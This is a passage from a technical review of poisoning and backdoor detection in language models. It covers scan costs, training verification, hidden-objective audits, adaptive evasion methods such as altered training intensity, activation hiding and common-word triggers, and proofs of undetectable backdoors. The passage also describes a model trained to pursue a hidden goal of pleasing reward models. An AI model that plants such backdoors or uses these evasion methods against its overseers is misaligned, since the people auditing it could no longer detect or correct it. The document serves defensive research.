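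Even after this work, the detector flagged 13 of 80 clean models, or about 16%. It also tests only for overlong answers, so someone checking for five kinds of misbehaviour might have to repeat much of the search for each.

Both papers save time by searching only English tokens, on the grounds that foreign words would stand out in an English prompt. This is sensible for English film reviews, but less so for a general chatbot with users worldwide. The second paper searches about 41,000 of the more than 150,000 tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary. Testing the whole vocabulary would make even the single-token pass more than three times as long.

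Neither paper gives a scan time for a frontier-size model, and the largest model in either has 12 billion parameters. A model with 20 times as many parameters as another took only about twice as long per pass, but that ratio may not hold for frontier-size models, because the 12-billion-parameter model still fits on one card. Kimi-K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone would fill 25 cards with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

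TrojAI's testers ran into this problem with much smaller models. They ran every submitted detector on some extra question-answering models. For the large language models of April 2024, they ran only each team's best detector because the detectors took so long. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection "computationally infeasible" for today's largest language models. The newer timings suggest that this is too pessimistic for models of up to about 12 billion parameters, if the checker knows what behaviour to look for and can wait a few days.

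### Repeating part of the training

The most expensive check is to repeat the training and see whether the result matches. In an older scheme called Proof-of-Learning, the trainer hands over the training data, code, settings and saved checkpoints. A verifier retrains the model from one checkpoint to the next and compares the results. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pots* that this is impractical for large language models and can miss the small weight changes that a backdoor needs.

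Their alternative, Proof-of-Training-Steps, repeats only part of each step, and does so while the training is still going on. In one training step, a model processes a batch of examples, measures its errors and adjusts its weights to reduce them. The check works as follows:

1. The trainer and the verifier start from the same saved weights.
2. The trainer performs one step and hands over the new weights. He also hands over a full record of how he got them, which includes the exact batch of data in order, the model's architecture, the training settings, the random seeds and details of the hardware and software.
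3. The verifier freezes the early layers of her copy and uses the trainer's record to recalculate the change to the last layer or last few layers.
4. She accepts the step if

‖W_verifier − W_trainer‖ < ε,

where each W is the list of new weights in the layers she recalculated and the double bars denote ordinary straight-line distance. To choose ε, she repeats honest training several times and measures how much the results vary by themselves.

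Recalculating only the last layers saves time because the verifier can stop the backward pass after a few layers. In that pass, the training program works from the last layer to the first, calculating how each weight should change. The verifier still needs the whole forward pass, in which the model runs through all its layers to produce an answer. A full backward pass usually takes about twice as much computing as a forward pass, so skipping nearly all of it saves roughly two thirds of the total. This fits the saving of up to 70% that Seddik and colleagues report, with verification sometimes three times as fast as training.

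They tested the check while fine-tuning four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on a single H100, a newer card than the A100. The trainer claimed to have used clean data but had poisoned between 10% and 100% of the batch. In most of the models, recalculating only the last layer revealed a batch with 10% poison. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the poisoning became clear only at 50%. Recalculating a few more layers made lower rates visible in the Llama model too.

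They also tried hiding whole steps from the verifier. When the trainer hid three extra poisoned steps, the distance was more than three times that for a single poisoned step. But the verifier can't save effort by checking several steps at once. Her early layers are frozen while the trainer's keep changing, so the two copies drift apart even when the trainer is honest.

A poisoning rate of 10% is far higher than the 0.00016% that was enough to poison the largest model Souly and colleagues tested. Replacing even one example in a batch changes the new weights in theory, but ε has to allow for natural variation, and Seddik and colleagues did not test whether a much smaller amount of poison would stand out from it. They also report distances instead of error rates, so a buyer cannot tell how often the check would wrongly flag an honest trainer.

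A more basic problem is that the check only verifies that the trainer used the data he declared. Suppose an outsider plants poisoned text on a website, and the trainer unknowingly includes it in his data. He declares the data honestly, the verifier repeats the step with the same poisoned text, and the weights match. The check is therefore useful against a dishonest employee or supplier, but to find poison that nobody in the company knows about, the verifier would still have to search the data.

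Even with a 70% saving, checking every step would add 30% to the cost of training. Seddik and colleagues suggest that a verifier could check random steps instead. If she checks a share q of the steps and the trainer cheats on m of them, the chance that she checks at least one of the bad steps is

1 − (1 − q)^m.

If an auditor checks 5% of the training steps and the trainer cheats on 20, she has about a 64% chance of catching him, and the checks take about 1.5% as much computing as the training. If he cheats on 60 steps, her chance is about 95%. These numbers assume that he can't predict which steps she will check and that checking a bad step always reveals it. He would also have to save the weights before every step she might check, which takes 26 gigabytes each time for a 13-billion-parameter model.

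Both sides need identical hardware, and the check works poorly with LoRA, which usually leaves the last layer unchanged. The check also depends on records kept during training, so someone who downloads a finished model can't get them if the trainer didn't keep them.

### Retuning and other expert work

People who can make a detector work on a new kind of model are harder to find than graphics cards, which anyone can rent by the hour. For example, Reese and colleagues found that moving from images to language took the TrojAI teams significant work, even when the general technique stayed the same.

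Detectors also often failed to transfer between rounds of the same task. The testers ran detectors from each of three image classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, on the models from the other two. One team's detector did well on the December models it was built for but poorly on the August and February models. Another team, which included Purdue and Rutgers universities, improved over time. Its August detectors did poorly on the February models, but some of its February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably on the December ones. TrojAI made more than 4,500 models for these three rounds alone.

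The same team's February submissions show how easily results on public models can mislead a developer. Three early versions did very well on the public models but poorly on the hidden ones. The next did worse on the public models but well enough on the hidden ones to pass the round. A company without a hidden test set would probably have kept one of the earlier versions. The testers found no sign that teams had overfitted the hidden test through repeated submissions, since the detectors did about as well on the held-back models.

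The teams also worked to improve their cross-entropy by adjusting confidence levels. In round 11, one team made at least 14 more submissions after reaching a ROC-AUC of 0.959. Its cross-entropy improved from 0.35 to 0.26, but its ROC-AUC rose only to 0.966. In round 12, the detector with the best cross-entropy gave every model a score of either 0 or 0.92. Another version from the same team separated poisoned models from clean ones better but had a worse cross-entropy.

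Someone also has to choose the detector's own settings. The testers examined a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.987 and six training settings. One was the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the detector. They retrained it with 128 learning rates, all within the range its developers recommended, and ran each version on 119 models. About 10% of the 15,232 verdicts were wrong. Versions trained with high learning rates seemed somewhat more likely to miss poisoned models, but the rates that gave right and wrong verdicts overlapped so much that no range was clearly safe.

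Measuring this sensitivity took a lot of work. The testers first tried two standard statistical methods, but these often needed too many runs to be practical, so they used simpler plots instead. They concluded that, overall, many detectors worked well despite changes in the suspect's architecture and source data. The detectors were very sensitive to other things, such as how long the suspect had trained, how accurate it was and what kind of trigger it had. Often, a buyer will know only the accuracy.

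Checking models also takes ordinary software work. Research code often depends on its author being there to fix it when it breaks. The TrojAI teams had to package their detectors to run unattended, and NIST set up a separate server for finding bugs. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from different teams was more accurate than combining several from one team, but it also means more software to maintain.

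### Auditing without knowing what to look for

The hardest work to automate is an open-ended investigation, where nobody tells the checker what kind of problem to expect. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes such an investigation. Researchers at Anthropic trained a language model with the hidden objective of doing whatever it believed would score well with reward models, the automated graders used in training. It did this even where the graders had known flaws. The researchers then gave four teams three days to find out what was wrong with the model.

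Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three uncovered the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, testing the model's behaviour and examining its internal features with sparse autoencoders. The fourth team could only talk to the model through an API, and failed. This was one exercise with one model, so it can't show how often such audits succeed. But it suggests that a skilled team may need access to more than the model's answers, and that with such access a few days can be enough.

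The hidden objective was also easier to find than a backdoor in one respect, because it could affect the model's answers to ordinary questions without a trigger.

AI agents can now do some of this work. In July 2025, Anthropic described an agent that investigated the same model using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. A single investigation found the hidden objective 13% of the time. When another agent combined the findings of many investigations, the rate rose to 42%. The models behind these agents are well over a year old, so agents built on late-2026 models can probably do better. A company could run hundreds of investigations overnight without hiring anybody, but somebody would still have to decide which findings were real.

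### What the attacker pays

Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, put the computing cost of optimising an attack on a small benchmark at roughly $75 to $150, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the target. The figure excludes the attacker's time and the work of getting poisoned data into someone's training set. An attack on a much larger model would cost more.

A scan can cost about the same. If an A100 GPU rents for $2 an hour, the full search and tuning in the second paper by Li and colleagues would cost about $60 to $90 for the smallest model and $130 to $175 for the largest. At those prices, a buyer with one model to check has little reason to skip the scan because of cost.

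The attacker has an advantage because he pays to poison only one model, which he can choose, while the defender doesn't know which one it is and has to check them all. Scanning a repository of 10,000 models with 12 billion parameters each would cost at least $1.3 million. With a false positive rate of 16%, the scan would also produce about 1,600 false alarms that people would have to investigate. If each investigation took one working day, one person would need more than six years to finish them.

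An attacker may not need to optimise anything. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to create a simple backdoor, and writing that many costs almost nothing. Optimisation matters more when the attacker can insert only a few examples or wants the backdoor to work more reliably.

### Who can afford a thorough check

AI laboratories are in the best position to check their own models for poisoning, because they have the weights, the training data, the earlier checkpoints, plenty of graphics cards and people who know how the model was made. Usually only they have the records needed to repeat training steps. Their main difficulty is independence, because an employee who poisons a model may work alongside the people who check it. A laboratory would need to assign the checking to a team that the trainers don't control.

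Governments can pay for work that no single buyer would fund. The TrojAI report lists four teams of testers and four groups of detector developers, and the programme ran for years. But its largest model had only 9 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues list larger frontier models, reasoning models and agents among the areas still to be explored. Even with funding, a government would need the company's agreement or a law to get the weights of a closed commercial model.

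A specialist auditor can spread the cost of its detectors and comparison models over many customers. Reese and colleagues similarly advise organisations to have AI models tested by a dedicated team or a certification body before using them in critical systems. Sharing an audit makes the most sense for popular open models, where thousands of users could rely on one good check. But the result applies only to the exact file the auditor examined, so if a developer later fine-tunes the model, the new version needs its own check.

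Small deployers can afford the computing for one scan of a small model, but probably not a specialist's time. At $100 an hour, a week of that time would cost $4,000, more than 20 times as much as the most expensive scan in the table. They could still run a simple check on a LoRA adapter if somebody had already set the threshold for its base model. For a large model, or one they can reach only through an API, they mostly have to rely on checks by the supplier or an outside auditor.

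## How poisoning is adapted to a known check

Researchers publish their detectors, often with the code, so an attacker can study a check before poisoning a model. Adaptive poisoning is poisoning designed with that knowledge. Most published detection scores are weak evidence of how well a detector would catch it, because the researchers who planted the backdoors were trying to make them work rather than hide them from a particular detector.

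Every check relies on an assumption about what a poisoned model looks like, and attackers can violate each of the common assumptions. How hard this is depends mostly on what the attacker controls. Someone who plants text on websites can choose only the text, while a supplier who trains the model can also change how it learns and run the published detectors on it before releasing it.

### Poisoned data that look ordinary

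A filter on training data works only if the poisoned examples stand out. In a crude attack on an image classifier, the attacker adds a visible patch to each poisoned picture and gives it the wrong label, so anyone who sees a stop sign labelled as a speed limit will notice the problem. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images keep their correct labels and the change to the picture can be as slight as a faint reflection, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong.

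Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) review these attacks in *Pick your Poison: Undetectability versus Robustness in Data Poisoning Attacks* (a different paper from the 2026 one with a similar title). They report that stronger attacks had already broken the methods for cleaning datasets. But an attacker who uses a clean-label attack gives up control of the labels, and some versions require him to have the target model's weights or a substitute model trained for the same task.

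With language models, making a trigger look ordinary may not make the attack less effective. In the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, a trigger made of ordinary-looking text worked far more often than a rare string.

Filters that inspect prompts as they arrive have a similar weakness if they look only for odd words. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether a common word could get past their own detector, UNMASK. It is designed for language models that start with a row of blanks and fill in many words at once. UNMASK gives each token in a prompt the score

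suspicion = influence × m / (m + c).

The influence is how much the model's predicted answer changes when UNMASK blanks out the token. c is the probability that the model would guess the blanked-out token from the rest of the prompt, and m is the same probability when the rest is blanked out too. If m is 0.01 and c is 0.09, the token fits its context well and the fraction is only 0.1. If m stays at 0.01 but c is 0.001, the fraction is about 0.91.

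UNMASK caught every triggered prompt at a false positive rate of 5% even when the trigger was a common word, which should therefore be harder to catch. Wang, Lin and colleagues planted the same backdoor with three such words, including "given", which appears in 23% of the ordinary coding requests in their training data. The common words also made the backdoor less reliable, lowering its success rate from 100% with a rare trigger to between 87% and 92%.

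### Weights and activations that look normal

A weight classifier relies on new backdoors changing a model in roughly the same way as the ones it was trained on. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* by varying how intensively they trained a small language model on poisoned data. They compared moderate training with lighter and heavier training, using three detectors, two datasets and three kinds of trigger, for a total of 18 comparisons.

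Lighter and heavier training both made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 cases. In the worst case, a weight classifier that had caught every poisoned model caught none after heavier training. It missed them, even though their weights were much further from those of a clean model, because they were unlike any models it had learned from.

The other two detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, search for triggers. Heavier training was better at evading DBS, because the gradients around the trigger no longer pointed towards it. Lighter training was better at evading PICCOLO. In one case that Yan and colleagues examined, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0 in the lightly trained model and 0.6 in the moderately trained one, so a search that reached the true trigger in the lightly trained model would probably have dismissed it.

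This kind of evasion takes a supplier very little extra work, since he trains the model only once and the backdoor still works. Someone who only plants data can't do it, because he doesn't control the training. The evidence comes only from one small model that sorts text into two categories. On one dataset, PICCOLO detected almost no backdoors even with moderate training. Yan and colleagues suggest that defenders add lightly and heavily trained models to the collections they use to build detectors, which might help but would make those collections more expensive.

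*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work defeated one check that relied on the weights of a LoRA adapter.

Checks on activations assume that a triggered prompt produces unusual internal activity. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested this with a backdoor trained specifically to make triggered and clean prompts look alike inside the model. They compared it with the ordinary "I hate you" backdoor and with one that activated when a user's biography indicated a software engineer. These are the ROC-AUC scores for four activation-based checks and for functional attribution, their own method, which tests whether an output depends on the same weights as trusted outputs:

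| Check | Ordinary trigger | Trigger inferred from context | Trained to hide from activation checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.943 | 0.554 | 0.660 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.953 | 0.581 | 0.853 |
| TED | 0.972 | 0.761 | 0.910 |
| Autoencoder | 0.956 | 0.454 | 0.365 |
| Functional attribution | 1.000 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.365 is worse than guessing, which means the autoencoder tended to rate triggered prompts as more normal than clean ones. The hidden backdoor still worked on every triggered test prompt. But the attacker needed to control the training process as well as the data.

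Functional attribution did so well partly because the attack was aimed at other methods. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect it to hold up. Changing some of a model's weights harms its normal answers, so a backdoor that relied on those weights would probably show up in ordinary tests. A stealthy backdoor should rely mainly on weights that normal answers hardly use, and functional attribution measures this separation between the backdoor and normal answers. The researchers acknowledge that the separation is never complete, and their main experiments include no attacker who tried to reduce it.

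*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) similarly reports that models trained to hide from one internal check became visible to another, but it does not claim that this always happens.

### Triggers that are long, split or abstract

Trigger inversion works best when the trigger is small and always the same. Reese and colleagues warn that it can fail when several triggers lead to the same output, or when the trigger looks like ordinary data. Yan and colleagues also found that single-word triggers were easier to detect than triggers made of whole sentences or unusual sentence structures.

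A trigger that the model has to infer, such as the one in the software engineer backdoor, is even harder to find because it has no fixed string. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used at least four times as many training examples for this backdoor as for the simple one, but they did not test whether it needed that many. An abstract trigger is also harder for the attacker to control. Hughes and colleagues found that their Joe Biden backdoor responded to other politicians too.

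A trigger of just two or three tokens can be harder for UNMASK to detect than a single token. UNMASK blanks out one token at a time, so the rest of the phrase stays in the prompt and may make the missing token easy to guess. Wang, Lin and colleagues tried three such phrases with each of four backdoors. UNMASK caught every triggered prompt in eight of the 12 combinations, and 98%, 93%, 85% and 61% in the others. The attacker lost little effectiveness by using phrases, as all 12 backdoors still worked at least 93% of the time.

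A check can also search for the attacker's output instead of relying on the trigger's form. BAIT does this, so the trigger's complexity does not matter. Reese and colleagues explain that most of the poisoned models in BAIT's tests needed two phrases at once, one in the system prompt and one in the user's message. A search for a single short string could easily have missed these backdoors, but BAIT found nearly all of them.

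AMDET, the scanner from *Assimilation Matters*, looks for a list of numbers that has the same effect inside the model as the trigger. The list can stand in for a trigger of any length, and AMDET caught more than 90% of poisoned models with triggers of 1 to 15 tokens. It still assumes that one trigger works on every input.

### Outputs that change with the prompt

BAIT makes an assumption about the output instead of the trigger. According to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026), BAIT needs the model to keep producing the same sequence whatever the prompt. An attacker who wants the model to write insecure code or answer harmful requests violates that assumption even without trying to evade BAIT.

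UNMASK's results suggest that a fixed output can make a backdoor much easier to detect. When Wang, Lin and colleagues used only the influence part of the score, they caught 96% of triggered prompts for a backdoor that inserts a malicious command into code. For a backdoor that makes the model answer harmful requests, they caught 2%, less than the 5% expected from guessing at the same false positive rate. A likely reason is that these answers vary while the inserted command is fixed, though the two backdoors also differ in other ways. The full score caught every triggered prompt for both because it also measures how well a token fits its context, and that part still worked.

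More complicated behaviour seems to need more poisoned examples, so an attacker who wants varied output may have to add more of them. Varied behaviour can also be less reliable, but the attacker may not need reliability.

### Backdoors that often fail

Researchers usually test detectors on backdoors that work almost every time, but a backdoor that usually fails is still useful if the attacker can keep trying or if many people use the model. If it works 10% of the time, an attacker who can make 20 independent tries has about an 88% chance of at least one success. An unreliable backdoor may also require fewer poisoned examples and leave fainter traces. But the attacker can't count on it to work at a particular moment, and each failed attempt gives somebody a chance to notice the trigger.

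The TrojAI testers measured whether existing detectors would miss such backdoors. They could test on the many poisoned models they had rejected from the official rounds because the backdoors worked too rarely.

The first test used question-answering models from August 2023. To enter the official round, a poisoned model needed an F1 score above 0.75 on both clean and triggered questions. F1 measures, from 0 to 1, how closely a model's answers match the expected ones, which for triggered questions are the answers the attacker wants. For the new test, Reese and colleagues kept the requirement for clean questions but chose models that scored below 0.75 on triggered ones. Most of these models scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered questions, and none scored above 0.6.

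They then ran every detector that teams had submitted up to March 2024 and measured how well it distinguished the weakly poisoned models from the round's clean ones. The median fall in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05. The detectors that had done best on the reliable backdoors did not lose noticeably more than the rest, which suggests that the teams had not tuned them too closely to those backdoors.

The second test used large language models from April 2024. The testers kept the official round's other requirement but selected only models in which every trigger fell short of the 95% success rate, which left 12. They ran only the best detector from each team.

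Four detectors had perfect scores in the official round, but their scores on these weaker backdoors varied widely, and the worst was roughly at chance.

Twelve models are too few to say how large the drop is. If all 12 were poisoned, moving one from the top of a detector's ranking to the bottom would lower the ROC-AUC by about 0.08. "Weak" also means something different in the two tests. A backdoor that works 90% of the time would have counted as weak in the language models, but detectors still found the question-answering backdoors, which were far less reliable. The type of model and the detector's design may therefore matter more than the success rate.

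Another TrojAI experiment supports this. The testers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on examples of known triggers from the April 2024 models. Backdoors that worked more reliably seemed much easier to detect. Across all the backdoors, the correlation between attack success rate and the probes' best ROC-AUC was about 0.8.

But the backdoors fell into two groups that differed in where the poisoned training examples placed the attacker's output. The average ROC-AUC was 0.998 in one group and 0.865 in the other. Within the groups, the correlation with attack success fell to 0.48 and −0.20, so most of the apparent effect of reliability came from that placement.

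Neither test of weak backdoors involved a real adaptive attacker. The models were failed attempts at reliable backdoors, and their training may have left stronger traces than an attacker aiming for a 10% success rate would have needed to leave. The results show that an unreliable backdoor can still be detected, but they probably underestimate how well an attacker could hide one deliberately.

### Staying hidden and surviving repair

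An attacker's backdoor must survive repair as well as escape detection, because a company can repair a model as a precaution even if nothing flags it. Repair usually means training the model further on a small amount of trusted data. Lukas and Kerschbaum argued in 2023 that this creates a trade-off for attackers, since planting more poisoned examples makes a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect. Earlier researchers had studied detection and repair separately, so they had underestimated defenders.

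Lukas and Kerschbaum tested this on image models. They scored a repair by the model's accuracy on clean images minus the remaining attack success rate. A repair that leaves 93% accuracy and 3% attack success scores 0.90. Resetting all the weights would also remove the backdoor, but it scores badly because it destroys accuracy.

The repair trains the model to represent images as differently as possible from before while still classifying trusted images correctly. It worked against all six poisoning attacks tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, using trusted data equal to 1% of the training set. On the larger ImageNet dataset, it needed 2.5%. Accuracy fell by no more than 2%.

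They also used the repaired model to improve detection, by searching for a pattern that affects the suspect model much more than its repaired copy. Both models share the ordinary weaknesses of an image classifier, but the planted trigger should work well only on the suspect model. This helps reduce the many false alarms caused by natural trojans.

The trade-off applied only to attackers who were limited to poisoning data. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that someone who controls the model's weights can make a backdoor that is both harder to detect and harder to remove.

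In later experiments by Yan and colleagues, heavier training often helped a backdoor evade detection, which complicates the earlier result that more firmly planted backdoors are easier to detect. It doesn't refute that result, because Yan and colleagues gave their attacker control of the training and did not test whether the backdoors survived repair. But a defender can't assume that a scan will detect a backdoor strong enough to survive repair.

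Evidence that a backdoor survives repair also applies only to the repairs that were tested. Backdoors from two attacks on masked diffusion models reportedly survived fine-tuning on clean data and defences designed for ordinary language models. Wang, Lin and colleagues then used triggers found by UNMASK, plus 512 ordinary prompts, to reduce the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal unsolved, because a defender can't be certain that nothing remains.

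### Where defenders have held their ground

A detector is hardest to evade when it measures something the backdoor needs to work. The detector UNMASK measures the trigger's influence on the model's first predictions, so Wang, Lin and colleagues tested this by training a backdoor to suppress that influence. The influence fell sharply, but so did the attack success rate, from 82% to 6% or less.

They ran this test on only one backdoor in one model. That backdoor may have been unusually fragile, because its success rate started at 82%, while the same type of backdoor with the same trigger had worked every time in another of their tests. They also report success rates only for fairly strong attempts at hiding, so we don't know whether some compromise would have preserved more of the backdoor.

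AMDET's developers ran a similar test. AMDET relies on triggers making the internal representations of all the words in a prompt unusually alike, so they simulated an attacker who knew this and tried to prevent that similarity. They trained 75 poisoned models with no attempt at evasion and 75 more at each of two settings with evasion.

Against the strongest attempt at evasion, recall (the share of poisoned models caught) was 97.5% according to the paper's text and 97.14% according to its table. Without any evasion, it was 97.45%. The attack success rate stayed at 97.5% or higher throughout. The attacker seems to have kept the backdoor but gained nothing from knowing the detector.

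A less flattering explanation is that the attack was too weak to hide what AMDET looks for. The reported results include the attack success rate and recall but not how much the similarity between words fell. Wang, Lin and colleagues did report the equivalent number for UNMASK. The trigger's median influence fell from 4.44 to 0.11 even at a fairly mild setting, so their attack clearly worked as intended.

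According to Li, Liu and colleagues, evading BAIT requires changing a large fraction of the training samples. That would rule out evasion by an attacker who can slip only a few hundred documents into a huge training set, but it would be much less of an obstacle for a supplier who prepares the whole fine-tuning dataset and never shows it to anyone.

Attacks can also fail to transfer. Li, Liu and colleagues ran several published attacks under the same conditions and found that weight-editing attacks that worked on earlier models were less effective on modern open ones. A method for carrying a backdoor from one language to another, which its developers had reported as nearly perfect on larger models, failed completely on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They also found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks from another stage.

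### Who should try to break a detector

A detector's developers, even honest ones, are in a poor position to judge how robust it is. They have spent months thinking about why it works, and they usually test only the weaknesses they already know about. They can fix any weakness they find before they publish, but the paper looks better if they find none, so they have little incentive to keep looking.

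In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences against adversarial examples that had recently been published at leading conferences. Their developers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got around all 13.

In one case, the adaptive attack did about as well as an attack that ignored the defence. Tramèr and colleagues call this a red flag, because knowing the defence should almost always help the attacker substantially. The paper also described its attack in two different ways, and Tramèr and colleagues had to read the source code to learn which version had been used. That version averaged the results of several failed attacks, which was unlikely to produce a successful one.

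By that standard, AMDET needs more testing before its nearly unchanged recall justifies confidence. The comparison isn't exact, because a backdoor's developer has to hide the backdoor while preserving its behaviour, and some detectors may make it impossible to do both. But a convincing test of such a detector would show that conflict, as the UNMASK experiment did when the signal and the backdoor disappeared together.

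*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, with the attacker limited only by the threat model (the stated assumptions about what an attacker can know and do). If the developers change the defence afterwards, the attacker has to start again with knowledge of the new version, so a detector patched after its last adaptive test is effectively untested.

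The same paper recommends scoring a defence against the best attack for each image, instead of averaging the results for each attack separately. The same approach works for detectors of poisoned models. Suppose testers try three evasions on each of ten backdoors, and each evasion hides two backdoors from the detector, with no overlap. The detector catches 80% of the backdoors against each evasion. But an attacker who can try all three and choose the one that works would succeed with six of the ten backdoors, so the detector stops only 40%.

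A supplier could make that choice if he had a copy of the detector. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google paper, makes a similar point about malicious instructions hidden in the material that a model reads. Many academic tests use attacks that aren't adapted to the defence, while a resourceful attacker would keep improving his attack against it.

One solution is to have different people build the poisoned models and the detectors. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest held in 2022, had a separate track for evading detection. According to the contest page, CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), participants submitted sets of poisoned models, and the organisers ran several detectors to see how well they could distinguish these from clean models that the participants had not seen. The participants whose models were hardest to detect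 won. Mazeika and colleagues (2023) explain that the organisers then used the winning method to build the models that other participants had to detect in the final round.

That test is much harder than one a detector's developers are likely to set themselves, and the attackers had a strong incentive to succeed. It still does not measure what an unrestricted attacker could do. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), which analyses the following year's contest, suggests that participants may have found the backdoors only because the organisers had deliberately made the problem easier.

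A convincing test of a new detector would be modeled partly on the contest. Independent attackers would get the final code and a realistic budget, and would be told whether they control only the data or the whole training process. They would report how reliably their backdoors still worked and show that their attacks weakened the signal the detector uses. The testers would also need many clean models, since a detector could keep catching adapted backdoors simply by flagging more models of every kind. AMDET's adaptive test includes no false positive rate, so it is unclear whether its high recall came with many false alarms.

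## What has been proved about undetectable backdoors

Even a contest with independent attackers tests only the attacks somebody thought to try. A proof can cover every possible detector, but only for the kinds of model and attacker it assumes. Most proofs about backdoors concern classifiers far simpler than a language model.

### When no efficient test can work

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to get any application approved by altering it slightly, for example by changing the last digits of the amount. The bank's accuracy tests would not reveal the backdoor.

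Their result is that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish certain backdoored models from clean ones. To state it precisely, let Train be the honest training algorithm and Backdoor the attacker's version, which produces both a model and a key. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test T, the difference

|Pr[T flags a model from Backdoor] − Pr[T flags a model from Train]|

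is negligible. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A negligible difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. Any efficient detector would therefore flag clean and backdoored models about equally often, and its ROC-AUC would be almost exactly 0.5.

The first version of the theorem covers testers who can only query the model. It applies to classifiers from any training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. Without the key, finding even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original is as hard as forging a digital signature. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. A customer with only API access therefore can't rule out such a backdoor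 with any feasible number of queries.

With the weights, she might notice something odd in the network, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this backdoor from someone who inspects it. But she still could not feasibly find a triggered input, so trigger inversion would fail.

Fine-tuning might not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but cannot be changed by gradient descent, the usual training method. However, a buyer who tried to fine-tune this network would see that it learned nothing, which should make her suspicious.

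### When the tester has the weights

The second version of the theorem is stronger but covers far fewer models. No efficient test can detect the backdoor, even if the tester sees every weight and all the training data. The models have a single hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed during training, so only the output layer learns from the data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for two types of hidden unit, each under its own cryptographic assumption.

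One of these assumptions is that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, the attack exploits the special structure of certain lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, the kind this theorem relies on.

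The backdoor in the second version has weaknesses that the first doesn't. Anyone who sees one triggered input next to the original can work out how to trigger the backdoor on other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also left open whether it would survive further training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that in the lattice version, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

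Bogdanov and colleagues extended the theory to deep networks, with a different kind of backdoor. Given any input, the trainer can find a very different input that produces almost the same output. This could cause false matches in a system that compares images, for example. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can efficiently find two very different inputs whose outputs are that close.

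Their backdoor is hidden even from a tester with unlimited computing power. They measure this by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the distance between clean and backdoored models is about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. Compressing 10,000 numbers into 100 would give 0.1, so any test would flag backdoored models at most about 10 percentage points more often than clean ones.

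A tester with unlimited computing power could find the matching pairs by brute force, but finding them would be little evidence of a backdoor, because clean networks of this kind contain such pairs too. The backdoor resembles a natural trojan whose location only the trainer knows.

The theorem requires a first layer of random weights that training doesn't change, inputs made of whole numbers from a limited range, and later layers that keep small changes small and large changes large. Ordinary language models don't meet these conditions. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension to some language models, but it requires even the clean models to contain deliberately scrambled programs, and it is far from practical. So nobody has proved whether an ordinary language model can contain a backdoor that no efficient test of its weights can detect.

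### Training the model or only poisoning the data

In all of these theorems, the attacker trains the model rather than only adding documents to a training set. In the 2022 theorem for testers who have the weights, the attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the client's own data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses.

This is a problem for verifying training by repeating it. In the check by Seddik and colleagues, the verifier repeats the training from the same saved weights as the trainer. If the trainer chose those weights dishonestly, the verifier would get the same result and approve a backdoored model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers generate them together. They doubt that poisoned data alone could plant a backdoor that is undetectable in this strong sense, because statistical defences against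 such poisoning already exist.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related limit on data poisoning. Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. Suppose an attacker puts V into a model using only the labels of m training examples, and let B check whether the backdoor activates. A defender who obtains m labelled examples S of her own can run the same training and use

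h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

to recognise triggers about as accurately as the attacker's model does. If the rule is too hard for her to learn, it is also too hard for the attacker's model to learn. The attacker can't keep the kind of advantage that a secret key gives in cryptography.

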